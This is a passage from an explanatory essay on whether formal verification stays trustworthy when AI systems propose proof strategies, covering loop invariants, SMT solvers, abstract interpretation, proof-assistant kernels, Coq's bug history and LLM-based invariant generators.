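# Does trust in verification survive when AI systems invent their own proof strategies?

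## What does a program verifier do, and what has to be trusted?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or a theorem satisfies a precise statement. For decades people supplied the ideas needed for these proofs, and AI systems now supply many of them. Does a verified result deserve the same confidence when no person chose the proof strategy?

A specification states precisely what a program must do. For a sorting program, it could require the output to contain exactly the input's items in ascending order. A verifier is any tool that reports whether a program or a proof meets its specification, and a positive report covers every input the specification allows. Testing covers only the inputs tried, so it can miss errors on other inputs. Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, calls this an absence of coverage.

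No verifier can settle every case. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they halt, and Rice extended the result in 1953 to all non-trivial properties of programs (Miné 2017, *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*). Some verifiers therefore need a person to guide the proof, some examine only a finite part of a program's runs, and some fail to prove certain correct programs.

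A verifier is sound if every claim it accepts is true of its formal model, a mathematical description of the program and its programming language used in place of the running machine. A sound verifier may waste someone's time by rejecting a correct program, but it never accepts one that violates its specification within the model.

### One loop and its invariant

The following program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n.

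```
i := 0
s := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

Its specification is that if n ≥ 0 at the start, then 2s = n(n+1) when the loop ends. For n = 4, the loop computes s = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and 2 × 10 = 4 × 5.

A proof cannot walk through the passes one by one, because n can be any size. It needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. For this loop a suitable invariant is

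2s = i(i+1) and i ≤ n.

Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, write the conditions that an invariant I must meet as three implications. P is what holds when the loop begins, B is the test that lets another pass start, Q is the specification's demand at the end, and I′ is the invariant after one more pass:

P ⇒ I, I ∧ B ⇒ I′, I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q.

The loop invariant must be true when the loop starts, each pass must preserve it, and it must be strong enough to imply the specification when the loop exits.

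At the start, i and s are both 0, so 2s and i(i+1) are both 0, and i ≤ n holds because the specification assumes n ≥ 0.

Now take any state in which the invariant holds and i < n, so that another pass begins. The pass replaces i by i+1 and s by s+i+1. Twice the new s is

2(s + i + 1) = i(i+1) + 2(i+1) = (i+1)(i+2),

which is the invariant's equation with i+1 in place of i. Since i and n are whole numbers and i < n, it also follows that i+1 ≤ n.

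The loop ends only when i < n is false. Since i ≤ n also holds, i must equal n, and the equation becomes 2s = n(n+1), which completes the proof for every n.

The proof needs both halves of the invariant. Without i ≤ n, the invariant allows a state such as n = 2, i = 3, s = 6, where the equation holds and the loop has ended but 2s is 12 and n(n+1) is 6. The proof then fails, even though no real run reaches that state. The University of Washington's *Practice*, a set of course notes, drops the other half in a nearly identical loop and keeps only the bounds on i. The verifier rejects the program with the counterexample i = 6, n = 6, s = 16, although the program computes 15. The notes also pair a sound invariant with a faulty loop that adds 1 too much on each pass, and the second condition fails.

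A bad invariant can make a sound verifier reject a correct program but not accept an incorrect one, because no invariant passes all three conditions for a loop that violates its specification. Soundness therefore doesn't depend on where the invariant came from. Methods that rely on this fact are called guess-and-check. An untrusted source proposes a proof strategy, meaning the ideas needed to complete the proof, and a sound tool accepts or rejects it.

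The proof above shows that s is right if the loop ends, but not that the loop ends. It also treats i and s as whole numbers of unlimited size, whereas with unsigned 64-bit numbers s overflows once n passes about six billion. *Loop invariants*, a lecture that proves a similar sum in the proof assistant Coq, deals with overflow by using an addition routine that halts the program if the result is too large, and by assuming throughout that this never happens. The theorem is sound, but if n is too large the program halts without returning a sum.

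Tools such as Dafny and Verus automate everything in this proof except the choice of invariant. According to the University of Washington notes, the tool first replaces the loop with loop-free code. It checks the invariant on entry, discards the current values of i and s, assumes nothing about them except the invariant, runs the body once and checks the invariant again. It then works backwards through this code to compute what must have been true beforehand, which produces a few logical formulas. The tool passes each formula to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. The solver searches for values that make the formula false. If it returns "unsatisfiable" every time, no such values exist and the verifier accepts the program.

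### Ranges in place of numbers

Some verifiers find invariants without help. Static analysers examine a program without running it, and many use abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. Such an analyser carries out the program's steps on descriptions of sets of states, and each description must cover every state that a real run could reach. An abstract domain is a simplified way of describing these sets. One of the simplest gives each variable a lowest and a highest possible value.

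With n fixed at 100 in the summing loop, the analyser tracks the ranges of i and s just before each test of i < n. Both ranges start as [0, 0]. The analyser applies the loop body to them, then widens the old ranges just enough to include the new values.

| Passes analysed | Range of i | Range of s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 3] |
| 3 | [0, 3] | [0, 6] |
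| 100 | [0, 100] | [0, 5050] |
| 101 | [0, 100] | [0, 5150] |
| 102 | [0, 100] | [0, 5250] |

The range of i settles at [0, 100] because of the test i < 100. The upper end of the range of s reaches the true answer, 5050, but keeps growing by 100 a pass without ever settling. Miné works through a loop with the same behaviour and explains the remedy, which is to speed up convergence by jumping to a safe bound. Here, the analyser replaces the growing upper end with infinity and stops. This establishes that i lies between 0 and 100 and that s is never negative.

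Those two facts are a true invariant that nobody had to write. They are enough to show, for instance, that i is a safe index into an array with positions 0 to 100. But the domain keeps separate ranges for i and s, with no link between them, so the analysis includes impossible combinations, such as adding another 100 when s is already 5050. If the specification requires s = 5050 at the end, the analyser cannot prove it and raises a false alarm about a correct program.

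A richer domain can reduce such alarms. The domain of polyhedra, for example, describes sets of states by linear inequalities between several variables, but takes longer to compute with. Even polyhedra cannot express 2s = i(i+1), because it contains the square of i. The designer's choice of domain thus determines in advance what kind of invariant the analyser can find. A template, which is a fixed form within which a tool searches for a proof strategy, limits the search similarly.

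The analyser also needs an abstract transformer for every operation in the programming language, which is a rule for computing how that operation changes a description. For example, the rule for adding two ranges adds their lower ends and adds their upper ends. If a rule leaves out a value that the real operation can produce, the analyser may declare a faulty program safe.

### A proof that the machine can check

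Proof assistants divide the labour differently. Lean, Rocq (Coq's name since 2025) and Isabelle are systems in which people write proofs and the machine checks them. Here is a complete proof in Lean that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor; exact h.right; exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem and gives the name h to the assumption that "p and q" holds. The second line consists of tactics, which are commands or small programs that each build part of a formal proof. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal "q and p" into two smaller goals. The first `exact` closes the goal q with the right half of h, and the second closes the goal p with the left half.

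The tactics produce a proof term, here `And.intro h.right h.left`, which is an expression that spells out the whole argument in Lean's basic logic. The kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks every finished proof, then tests whether this term proves the stated theorem. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) write the same theorem in three styles and point out that all three end in the same term.

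If `constructor` had a bug and assembled the halves in the wrong order, the resulting term would prove "p and q". The kernel would compare this with "q and p" and reject the proof. According to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten Lean's soundness, because each tactic must produce a term for the kernel to check. By the same reasoning, a tactic script from a language model carries no more risk of a false theorem than one from a professor, as long as the kernel is correct and the statement is the intended one.

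Proof assistants handle loops too. A Lean tactic called `mvcgen` turns a claim about a summing program into conditions much like the three above. The user must still supply an invariant, as Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* explains.

### Two designs

A verifier's trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be true. Its size varies greatly between verifiers, and the main difference is between tools that produce a record of their proof and tools whose own reasoning users have to trust.

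Lean belongs to the first kind. Its proof term is a certificate, a record of a proof that a separate program can check without repeating the search. Freer and Subramanian put the official kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++. Anyone who doubts the kernel can export the proof terms and run another checker on them. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker written in Lean that runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives the possibility of such checkers as a reason for keeping the kernel small.

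The trusted base includes more than the kernel, even when the kernel is small. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a strictest procedure, which runs several independent kernels on a proof from a possibly malicious source. Users must still trust several things: that Lean's logic is sound, that no bug affects all the kernels at once, that the program coordinating the checks and the sandbox isolating the untrusted code work, and that the theorem is stated correctly and readably. A proof can also enlarge the trusted base by running compiled code and taking the answer as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Freer and Subramanian report that this can be 10,000 times faster than computing inside the kernel, but the compiler then has to be correct as well.

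Most SMT-based verifiers follow the second design. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, translates a program and its specification into queries for the solver Z3 and accepts the program if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them (Philipp, 2026, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*). Verus does not check proofs itself, so a positive verdict depends on both the translator and the solver, which are large bodies of code. Dafny's verdicts depend on Boogie, a translator that several verifiers share. In *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)*, Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers (2021) considered it impractical to prove Boogie correct once and for all, because it then had more than 30,000 lines of code and a history of more than 5,000 changes.

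Solvers are a worry because verification depends on the answer "unsatisfiable", which comes with nothing to inspect. When a solver instead finds that a formula is satisfiable, it can print values that satisfy it, and a reader can check them by substituting them into the formula. Philipp found four solvers, including Z3, that wrongly answered "unsatisfiable".

Static analysers mostly belong to the second design as well, since they normally report their conclusions without a proof that another program could check. An analyser's code can be wrong even if the theory behind its domains is correct. *Checkification* (2025), a study that tested a static analyser, found bugs in the code for abstract domains and in the algorithms that re-analyse a loop until the computed ranges stop changing. The domain bugs were in experimental, partly finished domains, such as polyhedra, and not in the most mature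 ones. *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) describes a built-in check for mistakes in the analyser Mopsa. The check raises an alarm if the program can reach an assignment but Mopsa computes that no state is possible after it, because an assignment cannot rule out every execution.

The table compares what each kind of tool asks its users to trust. All three also depend on compilers, operating systems and hardware.

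| Tool | Form of the proof strategy | Must be correct | Can be wrong without letting a false result through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant with a kernel | Tactics and lemmas | Specification, axioms, kernel | Tactics, search programs, proposed lemmas |
| SMT-based verifier | Loop invariants and intermediate lemmas | Specification, translation into formulas, solver | Proposed invariants and lemmas |
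| Static analyser | Abstract domains with their transformers | Property to check, model of the language, transformers, loop-handling code | The choice of how much detail to track |

The effect of an AI-supplied strategy on trust depends on where the strategy enters the tool. Verus has a large trusted base, but an invariant written for it stays outside that base because the solver checks the invariant before anything relies on it. An abstract transformer in an ordinary analyser, by contrast, becomes part of the trusted base. The first two kinds of tool also let a writer skip a proof, with `sorry` in Lean and `assume` in Verus, so users have to look for these before they believe a positive result. Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, including the one that `sorry` adds.

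An existing verifier can be changed so that less of it has to be trusted. Parthasarathy and colleagues modified Boogie so that each successful run also produces an Isabelle proof that, if the final formula is valid, the program that entered the main stages of the translation is correct. The solver's answer about that formula needs a separate certificate. Philipp extended Z3 to produce such certificates, and verified checkers confirmed all 3,726 queries that arose in verifying 20 Rust packages, most of them from the checkers' own code. Those results no longer require trust in Z3, but the first stages of Verus, which read and translate the Rust source, must still be trusted.

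### Finding a proof and checking one

A certificate can be very short. Take four statements about two unknowns x and y, each of which is true or false:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of x and y satisfies all four. Philipp uses them to illustrate a common certificate format, in which the whole proof takes two more lines. Line 5 is "x, by 1 and 2", because if x were false, statement 1 would make y true and statement 2 would then fail. Line 6 is "contradiction, by 5, 3 and 4". Since x is true, statement 3 makes y true, and statement 4 then fails. Each new line lists the earlier lines it needs, in the order the checker should use them. The checker doesn't choose or search for anything, and it can be small enough for people to verify.

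Finding an invariant is harder than checking one. A person or program has to choose 2s = i(i+1) from infinitely many formulas about i, s and n, and no general procedure can find an invariant for every loop that has one. Once a formula has been proposed, three finite checks determine whether it works, as Bharti and colleagues observe.

The gap is wider still in mathematics. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) set out to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, 22,028,942 questions in all. No algorithm can answer every such question. But whenever one law does imply another, a finite chain of substitutions leads from one side of the second law to the other, and a reader or a program can check each step. People and automated provers searched for the answers over several months. Lean checked every answer, so the participants did not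 have to vouch for each other's skill or for the provers' code. The hardest case, a proof that one law does not imply another, took months to find and formalise and came to just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

Checking can take a lot of time and storage. Certificates for large logic problems can run to gigabytes, and Philipp needed about as long to certify and validate the Verus queries as Verus had needed to verify the programs. Some checks do not finish. An invariant that multiplies variables, such as 2s = i(i+1), leads to formulas for which no solver can guarantee an answer. Bharti and colleagues gave Z3 five seconds per query. A query that times out gives no verdict, so the program remains unproved and a sound verifier does not accept it.

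## Did confidence in verifiers rest on people choosing the proof strategy?

Confidence in verifiers mostly did not rest on people choosing the proof strategy. Since the 1970s, many proof assistants have been designed so that a badly chosen strategy cannot produce a false theorem. Static analysers are the main exception, because their designers' choices become part of the trusted base. But human choices did keep searches short and proofs readable, and they may have kept unusual inputs away from checkers with undiscovered bugs.

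### Templates for invariants

A program that looks for loop invariants needs a limit on its search, and for a long time people set that limit. *Invariant Synthesis for Combined Theories* (2007) explains that in template-based methods, the user specifies the form of the invariant and a solver works out the numbers in it.

Colón, Sankaranarayanan and Sipma, in *Linear Invariant Generation Using Non-Linear Constraint Solving*, presented such a method in 2003. Their template is

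c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ + d ≤ 0,

where x₁ to xₙ are the program's variables and the other letters stand for unknown numbers. One of their examples is a loop that starts with i = 2 and j = 0. Each pass either adds 4 to i, or adds 2 to i and 1 to j. The template for this loop is c₁i + c₂j + d ≤ 0, and the unknowns have to meet three conditions:

- The inequality must hold at the start, so 2c₁ + d ≤ 0.
- A pass that adds 4 to i changes the left-hand side by 4c₁, which must not be positive, so c₁ ≤ 0.
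- A pass that adds 2 to i and 1 to j changes it by 2c₁ + c₂, so 2c₁ + c₂ ≤ 0.

Any numbers that meet these conditions give an invariant. For example, c₁ = −1, c₂ = 2 and d = 2 give i ≥ 2j + 2.

The general method uses Farkas' lemma. By this theorem, a linear inequality follows from others that can all hold together exactly when someone can derive it by multiplying them by non-negative numbers, adding them up and, if necessary, weakening the result. In principle, the method therefore finds every invariant of the chosen form that the loop's passes preserve. Abstract interpretation doesn't guarantee this, because the safe bound it jumps to can be too loose. Colón and colleagues describe a loop in which i starts at 1 and only grows, yet the classic polyhedra analysis fails to find i ≥ 1 because two other variables weaken its result.

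The guarantee requires a lot of computation because applying Farkas' lemma multiplies the template's unknown coefficients by another unknown number, and solving conditions that contain such products can take exponential time. The method therefore works only for small programs. In a three-variable model of a moving robot, the formulas became too large to simplify, so Colón and colleagues searched only for invariants that relate two variables at a time.

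For the summing loop in the previous section, the template, like the polyhedra domain, can express i ≤ n but not 2s = i(i+1). No set of linear inequalities, however large, can prove that this loop computes the right sum. When n = 4, the loop starts at i = 0, s = 0 and ends at i = 4, s = 10. If both states satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does every state on the straight line between them, including the midpoint i = 2, s = 5. The real program never reaches that state, since s is 3 when i is 2. But an invariant that allows it must also allow the results of the next two passes, which are i = 3, s = 8 and then i = 4, s = 12, so it cannot rule out the loop ending with s = 12 instead of 10.

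Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna later extended the approach to polynomial equations in *Non-linear Loop Invariant Generation using Gröbner Bases*. The template a·i² + b·i + c·s + d = 0 does contain the missing invariant, with a = 1, b = 1, c = −2 and d = 0. Someone still has to choose the highest power in the template, because a loop that summed squares instead of whole numbers would need cubes.

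None of these decisions affects soundness, because Colón and colleagues proved that every solution to their conditions is a true invariant.

### Houdini's list of guesses

Houdini, a tool for Java programs, used a fixed list of guesses instead of a template. Flanagan and Leino built it because programmers were reluctant to write the annotations that the checker ESC/Java needed (*Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, 2000). An annotation might state that a variable is never null, meaning that it always refers to an object. A programmer could annotate only a few hundred lines of existing code an hour.

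Houdini generates its guesses mechanically. For each whole-number field in a class, it guesses that the field is less than, equal to or greater than certain other fields and constants such as −1, 0 and 1. For each reference, it guesses that the reference is never null. Then it runs ESC/Java and deletes every guess that ESC/Java refutes. Deleting a guess can invalidate others that depended on it, so Houdini repeats the check until ESC/Java refutes no more. The process must end, because the list is finite and each round shortens it. Flanagan and Leino also showed that it always finds the largest set of guesses that ESC/Java accepts.

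Wrong guesses do little harm. Houdini can guess both that a field is negative and that it is not, and ESC/Java will refute at least one. On three programs of between 500 and 11,000 lines, Houdini's annotations reduced the number of warnings from 56 to 11, from 252 to 41 and from 1,250 to 545. Flanagan and Leino drew up the list of guesses after studying programs that people had annotated by hand. They kept it fairly short because more guesses would make the tool slower. A list of simple comparisons could include i ≤ n but not 2s = i(i+1).

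Houdini's treatment of libraries was riskier because it often could not analyse their code and instead made favourable assumptions, such as that a library method never returns null. Flanagan and Leino acknowledged that this was unsound but accepted it because it greatly reduced false alarms. Houdini did not check these guesses, so contradictory ones could cause errors to be missed. If it assumed that a method's result was both negative and not negative, ESC/Java would infer that the method never returns and would not check the code after the call. Flanagan and Leino therefore picked the library guesses by hand so that they could not contradict each other. The choice of guesses mattered for soundness only for libraries. Even elsewhere, Houdini did not prove programs correct, because ESC/Java misses some real errors by design.

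### Hand-designed abstract domains

Abstract interpretation began as an attempt to stop relying on people to invent invariants. Cousot (2024) traces it to a summer school in 1973, where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing invariants. Radhia Cousot had the idea of calculating them instead, starting with ranges of numbers. Cousot and Cousot (1977) turned the idea into a general theory in *Abstract interpretation*.

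People still had to design the abstract domains and their transformers. In lecture slides, Cousot (2000) describes the 1977 method as checking a specification with a "manually designed" abstraction of everything the program can do. The designer has to show that each transformer covers every result of the real operation, and an ordinary analyser has no later step to catch a mistake.

Confidence in static analysers therefore did depend on people, but through their argument that each transformer is sound. That argument is equally good no matter who thought of the transformer. As long as the same experts did both jobs, users had little reason to distinguish designing a transformer from arguing that it is sound.

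### Proof assistants that ignore the source of a proof

In the early 1970s, Robin Milner built a proof checker at Stanford for a logic called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). Users had to spell out long sequences of repetitive steps, and the checker stored whole proofs, which quickly filled a computer that could address little more than 1 MB of memory. Paulson (2017) recounts in *Computational Logic* how Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, dealt with both problems. Users could write programs to automate the tedious steps, and the system discarded each step of a proof after carrying it out.

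Edinburgh LCF kept this safe by treating theorems as a special type of data. Only a small kernel could create data of this type, and each kernel function applied one rule of logic. For example, one function takes the theorems A and B and returns the theorem "A and B". A user's program could call these functions in any order, but it had no other way to make a theorem. A mistake in the kernel's own code could lead the system to accept an invalid theorem, but Paulson concludes that no user's code could, however faulty.

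A tactic in Edinburgh LCF splits a goal into smaller ones and supplies a function that should rebuild the original theorem once the user has proved the smaller goals. Paulson (2012) explains in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* that if the tactic is wrong, this function fails or delivers a different theorem, and the user has wasted some time.

Since Edinburgh LCF kept no record of its proofs, a sceptic had to trust its kernel. The de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, removes that need. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it stores the complete low-level proof in a form that a small, independent program can check. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, points out that someone who completely distrusts the proof can write the checker. That person then has to trust only the checker and the logic. Coq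 meets the criterion, and Lean's exported proof terms serve the same purpose. Isabelle follows Milner's design and normally stores no proofs.

Both designs ignore the script of tactics, and Isabelle's users relied on machine search long before language models could write proofs. Its Sledgehammer tool passes a goal to a collection of automatic provers, and Paulson wrote in 2022 of running six at once. Isabelle can accept results from certain outside programs without checking them, but it keeps track of every theorem that depends on such a result. It does not accept unchecked results in ordinary proofs, including those that Sledgehammer finds.

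Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* applied the same principle to programs from strangers. The receiving computer defines a safety policy that states what programs may do, and the producer of a program must supply a proof that the program obeys it. The computer checks the proof before running the program. This check is quick and needs no cryptography or third party, and the computer does not need to know who wrote the program or the proof. The proof guarantees only that the program obeys the policy, so a program can pass the check and still compute the wrong answer.

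### Proofs as a social process

Not everyone accepted that a mechanical check is enough. In 1977, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians read, referee and discuss its proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise the theorem, use it in other proofs and connect it with other areas of mathematics. Few theorems go through all of this, but the important ones go through much of it.

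DeMillo and colleagues did not claim that a proof is reliable just because an expert wrote it. They recalled that Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. They also described American and Japanese groups of topologists that obtained contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group's proof then supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

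They argued that proofs about programs never get this treatment. The specifications of real programs are long and messy, the proofs run to dozens of pages even for simple programs, and nobody has a reason to read them. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find the word "VERIFIED" and a proof of 20,000 lines. They concluded that verification was bound to fail in its main purpose of dramatically increasing confidence in software. In one of their examples, Jim Morris proved a fast text-search algorithm correct and built it into a text editor at Berkeley, but a system programmer who did not understand the algorithm later replaced it with a much slower one.

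The 1979 journal version, *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs*, also stresses that real programs keep changing and that methods for small algorithms do not carry over to large systems. It "ignited a firestorm", according to Koenig's *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages* (2014).

W. D. Maurer replied the same year by comparing verifiers to compilers, which translate source code into machine code. Programmers trust a compiler without reading its output, and Maurer hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. DeMillo and colleagues had also objected that a formal proof cannot show that a specification matches what people informally want. Maurer agreed that this takes a separate, informal step, and held that neither that step nor the formal proof is valid without the other.

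Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), who quote Maurer's reply, returned to the dispute after thirty years of progress in *Social processes, program verification and all that*. DeMillo and colleagues had thought formal proofs hopelessly long, and had estimated that proving one of Ramanujan's conjectures from set theory would take about two thousand pages. Asperti and colleagues answered that a proof can cite lemmas the computer has already checked, so nobody has to write everything out from first principles. By 2009, mathematicians had formal proofs of the four-colour theorem, the prime number theorem and the Jordan curve theorem, of 30,000 to 75,000 lines each.

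They also argued that reading has limits. In any logical system, the shortest proof of a short statement can be arbitrarily long, so some theorems may have no proof that a person could take in. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, relied on extensive computation. After three years, the referees believed it was correct but said they could not check it thoroughly. Hales then started a project to check it with proof assistants. Formal checking can also expose errors in work that generations have read. According to Paulson's 2012 slides, Jacques Fleuriot found a mistake in one of Isaac Newton's proofs about planetary orbits while formalising it in Isabelle, and found another way to reach the result.

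The social-process argument gives little support to the idea that program verification was trustworthy because people chose the proof strategies. If DeMillo and colleagues were right, people never read most proofs about programs, even those written by people, so AI systems that invent their own strategies would not remove that safeguard. The loss could be greater in mathematics, because mathematicians did read each other's proofs and reuse the ideas in them.

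*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Aktagon Signals, 2026) summarises a post on Ivan Gavran's website. The summary accepts that communities give proofs much of their credibility, but treats this as an objection to one motive for verification, not to verification itself. It cites Igor Konnov's AI-assisted Lean proof that the Ben-Or protocol is safe as a reason why the claim that automation is out of reach is now much weaker. It still accepts that turning informal wishes into a specification is unreliable and that dependable software needs more than proofs.

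The Aktagon Signals article is less convincing on whether programmers would understand verified programs. DeMillo and colleagues feared that programmers who see only the word "VERIFIED" would be unable to modify their programs and would neglect other safeguards. The article rejects this fear for assuming the worst about tools and engineers. But it also attributes the new interest in verification partly to people's poor understanding of AI-written code, which suggests that the fear was reasonable.

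### Readable proofs

Paulson, who created Isabelle, supports small kernels but also wants readable proof scripts. He gives two reasons in his 2022 article. First, sceptical readers, especially mathematicians, want assurance that doesn't depend on computers at all, and they still see an independent checker as a large piece of code. Second, a readable proof can reveal a wrong definition, because its steps won't follow the reasoning the reader expects.

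Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order but, by mistake, does not require it to contain the input's items. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a kernel will accept a proof of this. A person reading the proof will see that it is very short and never mentions the input's items. The mistake is easier to overlook when the proof is unreadable. Paulson worries most about this in computer security, where he has often seen people formalise a protocol in dubious ways that favour the result they want.

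### Four jobs of human choice

Human choice of the proof strategy may have done four separate jobs. The table shows which tools relied on each.

| Job | Tools that relied on it | Possible result of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Securing soundness where no certificate exists | Static analysers, Houdini's assumptions about libraries | The tool declares a faulty program safe |
| Keeping the search bounded and predictable | Template methods, Houdini, static analysers | The tool runs for too long or finds no proof |
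| Keeping proofs readable | Proof assistants | People overlook a wrong definition or cannot reuse the proof's ideas |
| Keeping a checker's inputs close to those its developers had tested | Proof assistants, SMT-based verifiers | An undiscovered bug lets a false result through |

Only the first and last jobs directly affect soundness. A transformer for a static analyser does not need a human author if it comes with a proof that another program can check. Without such a proof, users have to rely on the designer, whose reputation is some evidence that the transformer is correct.

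Bounded search is useful in practice because it helps engineers predict what a tool can't prove. An engineer who knows that an analyser tracks only ranges can tell that it will never prove s = 5050 for the summing loop, and can choose another tool. But hand-designed tools were not always predictable, as the polyhedra analysis that missed i ≥ 1 shows.

People write proofs in familiar styles and rarely combine obscure features of a proof assistant without a reason, which has had the side effect of keeping the checker's inputs ordinary. A program that tries enormous numbers of possible proofs isn't limited to these habits, so it is more likely to hit a case that the developers never considered. How much this matters depends on how many bugs the checkers contain.

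### Bugs in hand-built proof assistants

Coq's developers kept a public record of serious bugs, *critical-bugs.md*, which covers stable releases since version 8.0. The edition that came with version 8.20 predates AI-driven testing and has 56 entries, six of which describe bugs that were still unfixed. Some of the bugs are outside the kernel and affect only coqchk, Coq's separate checker, or the command that lists the assumptions behind a theorem. An entry also doesn't mean that anyone had relied on a false theorem.

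Nineteen of the fixed bugs are in the code that decides whether two expressions compute to the same value. The developers had written much of that code for speed. One bug could make the system mistake one alternative of a data type for another if the type had more than 256 of them. Another, in the translation of names from Coq into the programming language OCaml, made the system treat True and False as the same.

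Some mistakes in Coq survived for years. An error in the rules for inductive types, the basic way of defining data, entered the code in May 2006, and the developers fixed it in January 2014. Another error was in the check that recursive definitions are well-founded. It probably dated from version 5.10, and the developers fixed it only in December 2008, during work on version 8.2.

The developers also estimated the risk of many bugs, and several estimates depend on how people normally use Coq. They rated the error in the check on recursive definitions "unprobable by chance". They expected one unfixed memory error to cause nothing worse than a crash "outside a deliberate attack". Other bugs require a specially made file or plug-in. These estimates are sensible for people who write ordinary proofs in good faith, but they are less reassuring for a search program that keeps anything the checker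 accepts, because it can find a bug without anyone intending an attack.

Ordinary use could trigger some of the other bugs. In one case, Coq failed to save certain logical constraints in its compiled files, and the developers noted that someone could exploit this by mistake. Enrico Tassi discovered the bug by running coqchk, a separate checker that did not have it, on a large mathematical library. But from version 8.11 to version 8.18, both Coq and coqchk could treat certain built-in operations as equal to anything. The developers rated the risk as high for any proof that used such an operation in a module's interface, and running both programs on that proof would not have revealed the problem.

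## Can loop invariants written by language models be trusted?

A loop invariant written by a language model is as reliable as the checks it has passed. False results can still pass these checks because the model may change more than the invariant, and because the software that translates programs into formulas and checks those formulas has bugs.

### Four guesses for the summing loop

Suppose a language model proposes an invariant for the summing loop, which should end with 2s = n(n+1). A checking program then writes three queries for an SMT solver, each of which looks for values that break one of the three conditions. In SMT-LIB, the input language that most solvers share, an operator comes before its arguments, so `(<= i n)` means i ≤ n. Without the lines that declare the variables, the queries for the full invariant are:

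```
(define-fun Inv ((i Int) (s Int) (n Int)) Bool
  (and (= (* 2 s) (* i (+ i 1))) (<= i n)))

; Query 1: can the invariant be false at the start?
(assert (and (>= n 0) (= i 0) (= s 0)
             (not (Inv i s n))))

; Query 2: can one pass make it false?
(assert (and (Inv i s n) (< i n)
             (not (Inv (+ i 1) (+ s i 1) n))))

; Query 3: can the loop end with the wrong sum?
(assert (and (Inv i s n) (not (< i n))
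             (not (= (* 2 s) (* n (+ n 1))))))
```

The guess passes if the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for all three queries. The checking program has to send them separately, because query 2 requires i < n and query 3 requires i ≥ n. If the program asserted all three formulas at once, the solver would return "unsatisfiable" for any guess.

| Guess | Start | One pass | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
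| 2s = i(i+1) | Passes | Passes | Fails at n = 2, i = 3, s = 6 |
| s ≥ i | Passes | Fails at n = 0, i = −5, s = −5 | Fails at n = 0, i = 0, s = 1 |
| s ≥ i and i ≥ 0 | Passes | Passes | Fails at n = 0, i = 0, s = 1 |
| 2s = i(i+1) and i ≤ n | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The guess s ≥ i is true in every state that a real run reaches. But the solver checks every state that satisfies the guess, including those that no run reaches. From i = −5 and s = −5, one pass gives i = −4 and s = −9, which makes the guess false. Adding i ≥ 0 rules out this starting state. If s ≥ i and i ≥ 0, then s ≥ 0, so the new sum s + i + 1 is at least i + 1, the new value of i.

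*LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds invariants in this order, one lemma at a time. Each new lemma only has to remain true after a pass through the loop from states where the earlier lemmas hold, so s ≥ i becomes acceptable once i ≥ 0 is in place. If the language model can't supply the next lemma, an older learning method takes over.

Models can also correct a guess using the values that break it. In one program that Bharti and colleagues tested, a model proposed the invariant sn = i − 1 without limits on i. The solver Z3 returned a state with i = 0 in which the guess held but the specification did not. The model then added a lower and an upper limit on i, and the new guess passed all three checks.

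### Why a wrong guess costs only time

Some systems pass the guess to a complete verifier instead of writing the three queries themselves. LEMUR, published in 2024, was an influential early example. Its proof rules let a verifier assume a guessed property while proving the target, but the guess then needs its own proof. If the verifier can't prove the guess directly, LEMUR prompts the model for another property that would help, and it backtracks when a guess doesn't lead to a proof. The target counts as proved only when every guess in the chain has been proved.

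Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, a system first released as InvBench, replaced this recursion with two queries. In their example, a program must never reach a certain point with x = 700. The guess x > 0 is true but doesn't help. The guess that x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 settles the matter, because 700 is a multiple of 7. For any guess, Quokka runs two queries in parallel:

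- Is the guess true every time a run reaches the point where it applies?
- Does the target hold if every run stops as soon as it violates the guess?

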